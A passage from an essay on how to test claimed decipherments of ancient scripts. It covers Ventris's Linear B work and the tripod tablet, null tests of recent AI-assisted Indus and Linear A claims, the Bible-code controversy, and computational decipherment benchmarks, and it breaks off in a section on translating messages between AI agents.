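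Homer mentions Amnisos, a harbour near Knossos. In syllables that would be roughly *a-mi-ni-so*, so Ventris looked for a word with sign 08 first and sign 30 third. He found only one, 08-73-30-12. Its second sign was already in the *i* column, as *mi* should be. Its last sign had to be *so*, which gave the second column the vowel *o*. Another common name, 70-52-12, then read "something-*o-no-so*", presumably *ko-no-so*, or Knossos.

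These names supported the sound values but did not identify the language, since a town can keep its name when its people change languages. A word that came out as "coriander" did not identify it either, because the Greeks had probably borrowed their word for the plant. The endings were better evidence. The adjectives from Amnisos became *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*, which match the Greek *Amnisios* and *Amnisia* if the scribes left out a final *s*. The words for "boy" and "girl" became *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, close to the early Greek *korwos* and *korwa*. Ventris distrusted the result and warned colleagues that this work would probably end in absurdities.

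Some of what troubled Ventris turned out to be evidence in his favour. The sign for "and" should have been *te*, as in classical Greek, but it was *qe*. Philologists had long ago inferred that early Greek had such a sound, which Latin keeps in *-que* ("and"). Ventris also worried that the tablets had no word for "the", until Chadwick explained that philologists expected none at such an early date. Ventris can hardly have projected onto the tablets features of Greek that he took for mistakes. Not all the philologists' predictions succeeded, though, since they expected the word for "on account of" to contain a *w*, and on the tablets it doesn't.

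Chadwick also provided some independent agreement. After hearing Ventris on the radio in July 1952, he copied the grid and spent four days transcribing tablets. He found 23 plausible Greek words, some of them new to Ventris, and the two men had separately reached some of the same sound values. Chadwick thought this left only two possibilities: the decipherment was right, or Ventris had planted the evidence. But two people who start from the same grid, spelling rules and Greek dictionary might make the same mistake. When Chadwick joked that a joint article would be "at the least a shared delusion", he came close to acknowledging this.

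### The tripod tablet

By November 1952 Ventris and Chadwick had finished that article, which gave values for 65 signs. Earlier that year, as *The Pylos Ta Series and the Process of Inventorying Ritual Objects* (2023) recounts, excavators at Pylos had found the tablet that best tested those values, but the new tablets needed cleaning and nobody examined them closely until the following spring. Carl Blegen, who directed the excavation, then tried the values on them. In May 1953 he sent Ventris the text of the tablet now called PY Ta 641 and asked, "Is coincidence excluded?"

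The tablet is an inventory of vessels, and these are the entries that Blegen could check against the pictures:

| Words on the tablet | Vessel in the picture | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *ti-ri-po-de* | on three legs | 2 |
| *ti-ri-po* | on three legs | 1 |
| *di-pa me-zo-e qe-to-ro-we* | four handles | 1 |
| *di-pa-e me-zo-e ti-ri-o-we-e* | three handles | 2 |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo qe-to-ro-we* | four handles | 1 |
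| *di-pa me-wi-jo ti-ri-jo-we* | three handles | 1 |
| *di-pa me-wi-jo a-no-we* | no handles | 1 |

The script has no sign for *tr*, so *ti-ri* spells *tri-*, "three". *Po* is *pos*, "foot", without its final *s*. Together they make *tripos*, a tripod. Early Greek had a special ending for two of a thing, and *ti-ri-po-de* has it exactly where the number is 2. *O-we* means "ear", the usual Greek word for the handle of a pot. *Qe-to-ro* is "four", related to Latin *quattuor* and to the *tetra-* of later Greek, and the *an-* in *a-no-we* means "without". *Di-pa* is Homer's *depas*, a kind of vessel. *Me-zo* and *me-wi-jo* mean "larger" and "smaller", which Ventris and Chadwick already knew from lists of older and younger children.

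Some of this agreement would have appeared even if the sound values were wrong. The same signs accompany every four-handled vessel whether or not they are pronounced *qe-to-ro-we*, so Blegen could have guessed their meaning from the pictures alone. The sound values added the prediction that the words would be Greek. If someone had shuffled the 65 values at random, the chance of the tripod signs reading *ti-ri-po* would have been one in 262,080, and the chance of getting both that and *qe-to-ro* would have been one in 59 billion. These figures overstate the case for Ventris, because he would also have accepted other words or spellings. If each word had a hundred acceptable alternatives, the chance of both matching would still be about one in six million, before counting any of the other words.

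Some details did not fit. The word beside three narrow-necked jars, *qe-to*, matched no known Greek word, although it may be an early form of *pithos*, a storage jar. *Depas* has an *e* where the tablet has an *i*, and translators of Homer usually call it a cup. In the third row of the table, *me-zo-e* has the ending used for two things, but the number beside it is 1. Chadwick attributes this to the scribe already thinking of the next entry, which does list two. Enough explanations of this kind could defend any decipherment, but one slip in an inventory is easy to believe, especially as scribes made similar slips in formulas that they repeated elsewhere.

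The tablet also has only 27 different signs. It indirectly supports the values of other signs, since confirming *ti* and *to* makes the rest of the *t* row more credible, but it could not expose every mistake. One of the 65 published values was completely wrong, and the sign it was assigned to, now read as *su*, does not appear on the tablet.

A smaller test followed in 1955. A well-known tablet from Knossos listed animals with horse-like heads, but its left edge, with the opening words, was missing. Chadwick found a fragment in the storerooms of the museum at Iraklion that showed half a horse's head and fitted the break. The opening words were *i-qo*, "horses", and *o-no*, "asses". The museum's director, who had considered the decipherment unproven, began to change his mind. The match for the second word is weaker, because the scribe drew the asses just like the horses.

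### Beattie's objections

A. J. Beattie, professor of Greek at Edinburgh and a former teacher of Chadwick's, rejected the whole system in *Mr. Ventris' Decipherment of the Minoan Linear B Script* (1956). Ventris died in a car crash that September, so Chadwick was left to answer.

One of Beattie's complaints was that the argument was circular, since finding a Greek word on the tablets proved nothing if Ventris had used that word to work out the sound of a sign. Chadwick replies with the example of a coded English message in which the nouns are XYZ and ZYX, the verbs are XY and ZY, and the adjectives are XYYZ and YZZ. If X is G, Y is O and Z is D, they become GOD, DOG, GO, DO, GOOD and ODD. It doesn't matter which word the codebreaker guessed first, because a wrong guess would have turned the others into nonsense. Linear B works the same way. The signs in *pa-ka-na*, "swords", also appear in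 the words for "all" and "bronze" and in many other words.

Beattie's point about spelling was harder to answer. The scribes left out many consonants and used one series of signs for *k*, *g* and *kh*, so a sign such as *ka* could stand for as many as seventy syllables. If Greek is about as redundant as English, a two-letter syllable supplies about 6.4 bits of evidence, and seventy free choices would cancel 6.1 of them. For a three-letter syllable, they would cancel nearly two thirds of the evidence. Chadwick replies that many signs had far fewer values and that choosing a value for one sign often restricts the next. He adds that the scribes knew which words existed, which explains how they could read their own lists, but a modern decipherer has to guess at the vocabulary.

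Decipherers had the most freedom when interpreting names, which make up at least 65% of the words complete enough to study. Beattie wrote that nobody could twist *qe-ra-di-ri-jo* into Greek. Chadwick read it as *Telandrios*, or "Farmanson", a name that no surviving text records. This answers Beattie, but it also shows that such names are weak evidence. Chadwick himself says that he could often think of several Greek names for the same signs and had no way to choose between them.

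The tripod tablet is a better reply because its pictures remove most of this freedom. An ingenious reader might get several Greek phrases from *qe-to-ro-we*, but it has to mean "four-handled" where the pots have four handles, and *ti-ri-o-we* has to mean something else. Beattie admitted that the tablet had probably done more than anything else to persuade classicists. But *PY Ta 641*, an encyclopedia article about the tablet, quotes his view that the match was "due to chance".

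Another sceptic, Ernst Grumach of Berlin, asked whether the spelling rules merely made foreign words look Greek. Chadwick answered with a list of words that appear beside recognizable pictures, including swords, horses and several kinds of vessel. The classicist Douglas Young told a story in which the rules turned the names of a group of fellows into the names of Greek gods. Palaima (2020) calls the story apocryphal and points out that the rules don't turn Young's own name into a god's, or the names of five other sceptics, including Beattie and Grumach.

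*The Ventris–Chadwick Correspondence and the Decipherment of Linear B* (Thompson, 2019) records that Beattie never accepted the decipherment. In 1959 he published a newspaper article comparing it to the Piltdown hoax, in which someone had planted a fake fossil human. The accusation matters because a text tests a decipherment only if the decipherer had not already seen it. The evidence that Ventris had not seen the tripod tablet is that it was still being cleaned when he and Chadwick finished their article, and that Blegen, not Ventris, was the first to apply the values to it.

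### Sounds without a language

A decipherer can get the sounds right and still not understand the language. The Etruscans wrote in a form of the Greek alphabet, so scholars can read their inscriptions aloud. But Etruscan has no close relative that scholars understand well, and Chadwick describes knowledge of the language as elementary despite a large collection of texts.

Scholars can tentatively pronounce much of Linear A with the help of Linear B. If a newly excavated tablet contained the name of a known Cretan town, it would be good evidence for the sounds but almost none for the language, just as the names Amnisos and Knossos gave little evidence of whether Linear B was Greek. Anyone who claims to have identified the language, as an AI engineer did in 2026, needs a new text in which their reading also gets ordinary words and endings right, preferably beside pictures that show what the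 words should mean.

### Linear Elamite

The more recent decipherment of Linear Elamite has not yet had a test as clear as the tripod tablet. People in southern Iran used the script between about 2300 and 1880 BCE, and archaeologists found the first examples at Susa in 1903. Desset, Tabibzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *The Decipherment of Linear Elamite Writing*, present a full account of the script, which they read as Elamite. They started from eight inscribed silver beakers that became available to scholars in 2018. In one proposed reading, a text names Puzur-Sušinak, king of Awan, and describes him as loved by the god Insušinak.

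The decipherers of Linear Elamite had an advantage that Ventris lacked, because scholars already knew some Elamite from cuneiform texts. But they had much less material. Language Log's *Decipherment of Linear Elamite* puts the number of known inscriptions at a little over forty, whereas the first season at Pylos alone produced 600 tablets. Royal inscriptions also tend to repeat names and titles. Repetition helps a decipherer find a king's name, but it provides fewer chances for a wrong sound value to produce nonsense and so be detected.

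According to ASOR's *Iran's Linear Elamite Deciphered* (2022), three of the five researchers worked on the script separately before joining forces. If they reached the same values independently, their agreement is some evidence for those values, although people who start with the same royal names will agree about the signs in them anyway. The evidence would be stronger if they had sealed their lists of values before comparing them, as Talbot sealed his translation.

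Critics also regard some of the texts as suspect, and some of the collections may have been acquired illegally. This is a problem for the decipherment because an object without a reliable record of where it was found offers little independent evidence of what its inscription should be about, and a forged text could mislead anyone who used it to work out the signs.

Desset and colleagues propose that Linear Elamite and the older Proto-Elamite script were two stages of a single writing system. Other researchers have begun to test this claim by applying the sound values proposed for Linear Elamite to Proto-Elamite tablets. Finding sensible names there would support the values, but failing to find them would be hard to interpret, since the two scripts may be less closely related than Desset's team thinks.

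A newly excavated Linear Elamite inscription would be a fairer test, ideally one on an object whose use is obvious. The team would publish its sound values first, and several specialists in Elamite would then translate the text without seeing each other's work. If their translations agreed, that would show that the rules left little to personal choice. If the text also read as good Elamite and suited the object, chance would be unlikely to explain the result.

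## Running the same method where it should fail

A new Linear Elamite inscription may not turn up for years, but if decipherers publish their code, critics can test a claimed decipherment much sooner by running the code on something it should not be able to read. On November 24, 2026, Siva Raj, an independent data scientist, announced on X that he had deciphered the Indus script with help from Anthropic's Claude. He said he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions, and that the best fit was Tamil, a Dravidian language. By December 4, National Geographic reports, an information architect named Harsha Garlapati had put Japanese, which nobody thinks was spoken in the Indus valley, through the same code and found that it could also "read" a seal from Raj's decipherment in Japanese.

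Claude first told Raj that the task was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Ventris had managed without one and asked how he had done it. The resulting method assumes that most signs stand for whole words and that many seals carry names and titles, arranged as an opener, a middle, a count and a closer. The AI judged what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and looked up the matching words in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda, the family that includes Santali. It then assessed which language's proper names fitted the seals best. Raj and his collaborator produced readings for 150 signs, 86% of the legible ones.

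Speakers of any language can read a picture of a fish as their own word for fish, so whole-word signs give little evidence of which language they record. The evidence for Tamil has to come mostly from the names, and names are a lenient test, as Chadwick found with the Linear B tablets. Garlapati asked whether someone could game the system by picking "picture-friendly" names. Japanese has plenty of those, such as Ishikawa ("stone river") and Yamada ("mountain field"), so a high score might measure how easy a language's names are to draw.

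### Comparing the real score with null scores

Garlapati's swap is an informal null test. A null test keeps the method, replaces the source or the assumed language with a wrong one, and counts how often the method still "succeeds". Let $s$ be the score of the real attempt, such as the share of seals it can read, and let $s_1, \ldots, s_B$ be the scores of $B$ attempts on wrong material. The usual summary is

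$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as } s}{B + 1}.$$

If there is nothing to find, and the real attempt had no advantage over the others, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It would then come first among 100 by chance 1% of the time. Suppose the method can read 66% of the seals as Tamil. If it can read no more than 40% as any of 99 unrelated languages, $p$ is 0.01 and the result needs an explanation. If it can read 66% or more as twelve of those languages, $p$ is 0.13 and the Tamil result is unremarkable.

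The swap to Japanese shows that getting a reading out of this code is not, by itself, evidence for Tamil, but it doesn't show that the Tamil reading is wrong. Raj claimed that Tamil fits better than Sanskrit and Munda, and it could also fit better than Japanese even if a seal can be read in Japanese. To settle that, someone would have to count how many seals can be read in each of many languages, using name lists of the same size compiled without looking at the seals. Garlapati also chose the comparison, and a critic can pick a language that fits unusually easily, just as a decipherer can. But the burden of proof is on Raj, since one of three candidate languages had to come first even if the seals have nothing to do with any of them.

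Raj and his collaborator ran their own control by scrambling the signs on the seals and testing each language again. They reasoned that a genuine pattern should disappear. This is a reasonable test of whether the order of the signs matters, but a poor test of whether the signs are Tamil, because order can matter for other reasons. Raghavendra (2026), in *On the Non-Specificity of Statistical Measures Used in Script Decipherment*, makes this point about shuffling in general, which can't distinguish syntax from ritual sequence or from the order of boxes on an administrative form.

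Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist who has worked on the script since 2009, told National Geographic that researchers should not dismiss new methods out of hand, but that the methods need rigour and peer review. Even supporters of a Dravidian reading have been much more cautious than Raj. In March 2025, Parpola mentioned his partly verifiable Dravidian interpretations of some two dozen signs in *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, a thread on a mailing list for scholars of India. He thought further progress would be very difficult and a complete decipherment impossible with the material now available.

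### Three languages from signs that encode none

The best null source resembles the real texts but is known to contain no language. Raghavendra built one, called SIGIL, three months before Raj's announcement. It generates seal inscriptions for an imaginary bureaucracy. A text may name a patron god, a guild and a rank within it, list goods with tally marks, and end with a validating emblem. The program stores each text's meaning beside it, but no sign stands for a sound or a word. The 3,000 texts average 4.6 signs, about the length of an Indus inscription. Many could fairly be described as an opener, a middle, a count and a closer.

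Raghavendra's target was an earlier claim by yajnadevam (2024), in *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*, who treats the inscriptions as one large cryptogram and reads them as grammatical Sanskrit. (At most one of the Sanskrit and Tamil readings can be right.) The published code had handwritten rules for only 32 signs and no full search procedure, so Raghavendra had to reconstruct the method. His program assigns a letter to every SIGIL sign, allows several signs to share a letter, and searches for the assignment that lets it cut the most texts completely into dictionary words. He ran it in three languages and scored it in three ways:

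| Share of SIGIL texts readable | English | Sanskrit | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best key, scored on all texts | 83% | 88% | 68% |
| Best key, scored on texts kept out of the search | 74% | 61% | 44% |
| Random keys, average | 7% | 6% | 9% |

Someone who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that the inscriptions were in English, or in Sanskrit. The random keys are an unfair comparison because nobody searched for them. A search through a huge number of keys will find some that do far better than average, whatever the source, so a fair null attempt needs an equally thorough search.

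Keeping some texts out of the search is a version of the tripod test, and here it also does not fully expose the fraud. An English key still reads 74% of the unused texts. Raghavendra kept exact duplicates on the same side of the split, but 51 common signs account for 80% of all sign occurrences, and the unused texts follow the same templates as the rest. A key that suits those signs in one set of short texts will often suit them in another. Blegen's tablet was a stronger test because it had pictures that the words had to match.

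Looser rules made things worse. When Raghavendra let the program insert the vowel *a* where convenient and add Sanskrit endings, it could read 97% of all the texts and 93% of those kept out of the search. He repeated the search on six random resamplings of the texts. With each key, the program could read more than 93.5% of the corpus, but the six keys agreed on only 9.3% of the sign values. If the program finds a different key every time, its readings are coming from the search. A decipherer can run this check without inventing a false script.

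Critics had already made the same point with parody. *The Pāṇini Protocol* (Ugrashravas, July 2025) offered a mock decipherment called "Jefferson's Key" and also used it to produce translations of a critic's tweet. Yajnadevam objected that its unicity distance was wrong. In *Most recent iteration of the same claim*, Farmer (2025) wrote that with enough ad hoc rules one can decipher Indus symbols, or random marks on lavatory walls, into any language. Farmer presents this as a consequence of the signs not being language, but it would be just as true of real writing. Enough ad hoc rules would turn Linear B into Sanskrit, so a failed decipherment tells us very little about whether the signs record a language.

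### Whether the signs are language at all

Farmer, Richard Sproat and Michael Witzel argued in 2004 that the Indus signs do not record a language, citing how short the inscriptions are and how rarely long sequences recur. If they are right, everyone who has translated the signs into Tamil or Sanskrit has projected that language onto them. The 2025 preprint *Indus Signs as Merchant Marks* develops one alternative, that the signs were used to administer trade.

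Rao and his co-authors replied in *Science* in 2009 with a measurement called conditional entropy. It measures how uncertain the next sign remains once we know the current one:

$$H = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often sign $y$ follows sign $x$, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ once $x$ has occurred. If every sign dictates its successor, $H$ is zero. If any sign can follow any other with equal probability, $H$ is as high as it can be. Languages fall somewhere between, because grammar restricts the next word without fixing it. Rao's group found that the Indus signs do too. According to Observatory's *Dig Labs Collaborative Research*, the non-linguistic comparisons, which fell outside the range of languages, included DNA and the programming language Fortran.

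The result rules out two possibilities, that the signs are rigidly ordered and that they are random, but very few things are either. The linguist Mark Liberman objected that non-linguistic processes can easily fall between the two, and Sproat showed this with a program that draws each sign independently, making some common and others rare. Its output has no order, yet its entropy was in the same range. Rao and his colleagues published a reply, and the argument continued for years.

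Raghavendra repeated the measurement with SIGIL. Converted into bits, the results were:

| Sequence | Conditional entropy |
|---|---|
| English letters | 3.5 |
| SIGIL signs | 5.2 |
| English words | 5.7 |
| SIGIL signs, shuffled within each text | 6.0 |
| Signs drawn with equal probability | 8.6 |

SIGIL falls between English letters and English words because its slots limit which sign comes next. It also resembles the Indus script on other measures that researchers had cited as signs of language. On the Indus seals, 82 signs fill 80% of first positions, but only 23 fill 80% of last positions. For SIGIL, the figures are 39 and 10. Other researchers had used a classifier to argue that the carved symbols of the Picts, in early medieval Scotland, were writing. That classifier put all 27 versions of SIGIL that Raghavendra tried in the category "writing: syllables".

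Rao's group had also found that Indus inscriptions from West Asia were much less probable under a statistical model of the core region's texts, and suggested that people there had adapted the signs to other content. Raghavendra gave SIGIL a trading outpost with two local cults and looser rules about sign order. The outpost's inscriptions were also very improbable under a model of the core texts, so regional customs are enough to produce the gap.

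There is an obvious objection, which Raghavendra accepts: he designed SIGIL with these statistics in view, so it isn't surprising that it matches them. It proves that a system without language can pass the tests, but not how often one would. For that we need two probabilities. If $L$ means that a system records language, $N$ that it doesn't, and $T$ that it passes, a pass provides

$$\log_2 \frac{P(T \mid L)}{P(T \mid N)}$$

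bits of evidence for language. If 95% of languages and 50% of emblem systems fell in the entropy band, a pass would be worth 0.9 bits. If only 1% of emblem systems did, it would be worth 6.6. Nobody has a representative collection of ancient emblem systems from which to estimate the second probability, so nobody can say how much Rao's result is worth.

The same difficulty applies to evidence against language. Sproat proposed in 2014 that when signs repeat within a text, a share of immediate repeats above 10% indicates a non-linguistic system. The Indus corpus scores 57.5% and SIGIL 64.6%, so the test correctly classifies SIGIL as non-linguistic. But SIGIL has tally marks, which repeat by design, and people who can write also make tallies. Rao and others disputed this measure.

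### A Semitic prayer on Crete

In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have deciphered Linear A as a Semitic language, an extinct forerunner of biblical Hebrew. He had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write programs that searched and organized the inscriptions. The newsletter AI Clambake credits him with a lexicon of 408 words and readings for 40 signs, 13 of which previously had no accepted sound. The newsletter's author, a friend of his, reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claims. In the Hacker News thread *Amateur may have cracked Linear A, a 120-year-old puzzle*, the same author, posting as Kosturdistan, offered "additional validation: his approach produces results". SIGIL shows that producing results is not enough to validate a reading, since its signs produced results in three languages.

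The breakthrough came from a formula that people inscribed at sanctuaries, apparently as part of a prayer. Its first word reads *a-ta-i-?-wa-ja*, where the question mark stands for sign 301, which Linear B lacks. Di Mino gave this sign the value *na*. The end of the word then contains the consonants *n-w-y*, a Semitic root meaning "to dwell".

We can run a null test on this step by giving the sign other values. Biblical Hebrew also has the roots *r-w-y*, "to drink one's fill", *q-w-y*, "to hope", *ṣ-w-y*, "to command", and *k-w-y*, "to burn". All of them could appear in a prayer, and the first would suit one that accompanied a drink offering. A Semitic root was therefore likely to appear whatever the sign's real sound, so finding one is weak evidence for *na* or for a Semitic language. The value *na* would gain much more support if it also produced sensible words everywhere else sign 301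 occurs, without new assumptions each time.

Others have read the same kind of text in a different language. Janke (2025), in *Are the Minoan Linear A PK Za 4–PK Za 18 libation invocations*, reads it as an early form of Greek from Anatolia. The American scholar Cyrus Gordon argued from 1957 that the language was Semitic, but most scholars have not accepted this, according to the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Is Linear A Semitic?*. A critic of Gordon's wrote in a letter to the Society that one matching word will not suffice and that "you need a system that unravels whole texts". Adkins (August 2026), in *Cracking the code*, still described Linear A as lacking a bilingual text or a known related language, one of which every successful decipherment has needed.

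In *Minoan Linear A* (1974), David Packard tested the more modest claim that Linear A signs sound like their Linear B counterparts. He compared the words produced by the Linear B values with those produced by deliberately false assignments that swapped the signs' sounds. The Linear B values yielded more matches with known names than the false ones. This is good evidence for many of the sounds, and it shows that a null test can support a reading. The matches don't identify the language, for the same reason that the place names Amnisos and Knossos didn't identify the language of Linear B as Greek.

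Di Mino could do the same with his lexicon. He would shuffle the sounds of the 40 signs, search the Semitic dictionaries again with as much patience and ingenuity as before, and count the words he finds. A person who knows that the sounds are false is unlikely to try as hard. It is easier to get the same effort from an AI agent, because somebody can give it the false sounds without telling it that they are false.

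### Famous rabbis in *War and Peace*

A null test can go wrong even when the arithmetic is correct. In 1994 Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg published a paper in *Statistical Science* about hidden words in the Hebrew text of Genesis. They looked for words spelled by letters at equal intervals, such as every tenth letter, and measured whether the names of 32 famous rabbis lay unusually close to the dates of their births or deaths. To get null scores, they reassigned the dates to the wrong rabbis 999,999 times. The correct pairing scored so well that they put the odds of a chance result at about one in 50,000. They also ran the test on the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and found no such effect.

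Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai explained the result in *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999). The rabbis had many names, titles and spellings, and somebody had to decide which to include. By making these choices differently, McKay and his co-authors got a similarly impressive result from *War and Peace*. They also ran new experiments on Genesis and found no effect.

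Sixteen yes-or-no choices about names give 65,536 possible lists. If their scores were independent, the best list would be expected to reach odds of about one in 50,000 by luck. Similar lists don't have independent scores, so in practice it would take more choices, but with 32 rabbis there were plenty available. Reassigning the dates could not reveal this kind of selection, because every reassignment used the same list of names. The control on *War and Peace* couldn't either, because a list that happens to score well in Genesis would not be expected to score well in Tolstoy. A fair null attempt would have let someone choose the names afresh for each text, with the same freedom and the same hope of success.

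Raj's scrambled seals may have the same weakness. If he and Claude decided what the signs depict, or which names to count, while looking at how well the real seals read as Tamil, then they fitted those decisions to the real seals and Tamil but not to the scrambled seals or the other languages.

### Hebrew in the Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript is an illustrated fifteenth-century book in a script that nobody can read. In *Decoding Anagrammed Texts Written in an Unknown Language and Script* (2016), Bradley Hauer and Grzegorz Kondrak wrote a program to identify the language behind a substitution cipher. Their best method was right 97% of the time on enciphered samples of 380 languages. A second program handled ciphers that also scramble the letters within each word, and recovered 93% of the words in 50 test messages in five languages. Their methods suggested Hebrew as the language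 of the manuscript.

These results are impressive, but every test message was in a real language and used the kind of cipher the programs expected. The 97% measures how often the program picks the right language when that language is on the list. The program must also rank one of the 380 languages first when the text is gibberish or uses another kind of cipher, and the tests didn't cover those cases. The missing null test would run the program on invented text with the manuscript's peculiar statistics, to show whether the top language leads by as much as Hebrew did.

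The reading itself offered little support. In its opening sentence, a woman makes recommendations to a priest, the man of the house, and "me and people", and the text needed spelling corrections before Google Translate could produce even that. Some of the sense may have come from the software, which tends to make its output fluent. Allowing free anagramming removes about 1.4 bits of evidence per letter in five-letter words, which would still leave more than enough evidence in English. Hebrew is less redundant because it is usually written without most of its vowels, but the manuscript has well over 100,000 characters. With that much text, the correct key should have given Hebrew speakers many readable pages.

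## Practising on languages whose meaning is known

Hauer and Kondrak could score their program at 97% because they had enciphered the test samples themselves. Researchers can test any translation method this way by running it on a system that people already understand, with the answers hidden, and then scoring its output. The experiments with unpaired French and English did this. Where no suitable system exists, researchers can make one, such as an invented language or a language model trained to keep a known secret.

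It is easier to hide the answers from the program than from the people running the test, who usually know them already. They can prepare the data or choose the settings in ways that help the program, often without meaning to.

### Ugaritic and Linear B

Scholars deciphered Ugaritic, an ancient Semitic language written in an alphabet of 30 signs, with the help of its close relative Hebrew. In *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019) gave a program 7,353 Ugaritic words and 41,263 Hebrew ones, without indicating which words or signs corresponded. The program had to pair Ugaritic words with their Hebrew cognates, words that descend from the same ancestor.

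The method alternates between two steps. First, a neural network learns to spell each Hebrew word from its presumed Ugaritic partner. A second procedure then looks for the pairing of the two word lists that gives the fewest differing letters in total between the network's spellings and the real Hebrew words. The network then trains on the new pairs.

The program identified 65.9% of the cognates correctly, compared with 60.4% for the best earlier system. When the lists contained only words that had a partner, it got 93.5% right. For Linear B, it had to match 919 words with their 919 Greek equivalents, and it got 84.7% right. In a harder test, closer to how Ventris began, the Greek list contained only 455 names, so about half the Linear B words had no partner, and accuracy fell to 67.3%.

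These are good results, but the test was much easier than the original decipherment. The Linear B words and their Greek equivalents came from a modern lexicon, which nobody could have compiled before 1952, and the researchers left out words with uncertain translations. Ventris didn't know the language was Greek. The program also used a different value of one training setting for Ugaritic than for the other languages, and someone working on an undeciphered script would not know which value to choose.

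Much of the information came from assumptions about how related languages change. For example, cognates usually keep their letters in the same order, and each word usually has only one partner. When the researchers removed one at a time the components that encode such assumptions, accuracy on Ugaritic fell to 0%, 0% and 8.6%. The assumptions are reasonable for Ugaritic and Hebrew. But the program pairs a preset number of words regardless of the languages, so it would also produce a list of "cognates" for two languages that have none.

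### Distant relatives and no relatives

Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020), in *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*, built a second system for texts without reliable word divisions, and added information about which sounds tend to turn into which. It raised accuracy on Ugaritic to 77.8%. They also tried it on Gothic, an extinct Germanic language that scholars can read, using three related languages in turn. The table gives the share of cases in which the right answer was among the program's ten best guesses, when it had no information about how the Gothic letters sounded:

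| Known language | No word divisions | Three quarters of them | All of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-Germanic | 82.0% | 76.1% | 86.5% |
| Old Norse | 21.3% | 43.5% | 55.8% |
| Old English | 4.6% | 25.0% | 47.2% |

The top row makes the program look better than it is, because linguists reconstructed Proto-Germanic, an ancestor of Gothic, partly from Gothic itself. Old English is a fairly close relative by the standards of lost languages, yet the program got almost nothing from it without word divisions.

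The researchers also used the system to look for related languages, by measuring how much of a lost text it could match with each candidate language and how confidently. The measure correctly identified the Germanic languages as relatives of Gothic, and Hebrew as a relative of Ugaritic. They then applied it to Iberian, a language of ancient Spain that nobody can read. No candidate clearly stood out, although Basque scored slightly higher than the others, perhaps because its sounds are similar to Iberian's. The result therefore doesn't strongly support the old theory that Iberian is related to Basque. The measure also can't distinguish a language with no relatives from one whose relatives are missing from the list.

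The program's Iberian guesses could be checked only against personal names, which a Roman bronze inscription records in Latin spelling. The right name was among its ten best guesses 60% of the time, or 75% when the program had information about the sounds. There were only 64 name elements to choose from, so ten random guesses would have included the right one up to 16% of the time. Like the town names in Linear B, these names don't show what the other words meant.

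### What newer systems achieve

*On automatic decipherment of lost ancient scripts* (Tamburini, 2025) reports a program that does better than these on the established tests and on three new ones. It is also designed to handle damaged signs and partial knowledge of the sounds, both common in real work. But Tamburini notes that all current decipherment programs compare a list of words from the lost language with words from a known one, so they still need a known language that may be related to it.

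Ciphers don't have this problem. *ALICE* (2025) presents a neural network that deciphered a 256-character passage from the Borg cipher, a seventeenth-century book in encrypted Latin, with an error rate of 2.8%. Earlier systems had error rates of 5.47% and 4.10%. The network was not given the language of the passage, but its training had included Latin. Having to pick the language from 16 known ones adds only four bits to the key.

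Large language models are harder to test because they have already been trained on most languages whose translations can be checked. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) therefore disguised ten well-known languages, including French, Turkish and Telugu, by swapping their letters and giving each an invented name. Given only a disguised passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced unrelated text. It did better with a dictionary, three sample translations and grammar notes, but only 11.9% of its translations into English, and about 1% of those from English, avoided the worst possible score on a scale that counts errors.

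This test may already be out of date. The models originally tested could not undo the letter swap even with step-by-step instructions, but GPT-6 Astra, which read the Marmont letter, probably could, and would then be translating ordinary French. A paragraph is much longer than the 28 letters usually needed to solve a simple substitution cipher. The swap also preserves French grammar and word frequencies, so a model that passed would have shown that it can learn an unfamiliar human language with the help of a dictionary.

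### Translating by induced belief

Artificial agents trained to solve a task together can develop a code of their own. Such codes are useful for practice because they may be very unlike human languages, yet researchers can record every message and see exactly what the sender saw.

Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, studied agents that exchanged lists of 64 numbers. In one game, two cars that could not see each other had to cross an intersection without colliding. The researchers translated the messages on the principle that two messages mean the same thing if they lead a listener to the same belief about the speaker's situation. Let $x_a$ be what the speaker observes and $x_b$ what the listener observes. The belief induced by a message $z$ is

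$$\beta(z, x_b) = p(x_a \mid z, x_b),$$

the probability of each possible situation of the speaker, given the message and what the listener can see. Nobody has to look inside the listener, since this follows from how often speakers send each message in each situation. The mismatch between $z$ and a candidate translation $z'$ is

$$q(z, z') = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z, X_b)\,\|\,\beta(z', X_b)\big) \mid z, z'\right],$$

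averaged over the contexts in which speakers would use both messages. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two beliefs are identical and grows as they differ. The translator picks the English phrase with the smallest $q$.

To adapt an example from Andreas and colleagues, suppose there are three equally likely shapes, a triangle, a hexagon and an octagon. One language has a word for each. The other has only "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. A listener who hears "hexagon" is certain of the shape, while one who hears "many" is left with two equally likely shapes, so the divergence is one bit. "Few" rules out the hexagon, so its divergence is infinite. The translator therefore translates "hexagon" as "many".

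But if the listener's job is to pull a lever marked "large" or "small", "few" works better. It makes the listener think of the triangle, which is large, and pull the right lever for the wrong reason. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them.

They also prove that matching beliefs limits the loss of reward in cooperation. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the mismatch is at most $D$, a rational listener who relies on the translation loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ on average. The guarantee is weak unless the match is very close. A mismatch of one bit, or about 0.69 in the natural units the formula uses, gives a bound of 1.18, which is above the maximum reward. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.1 requires a $D$ of at most 0.005.

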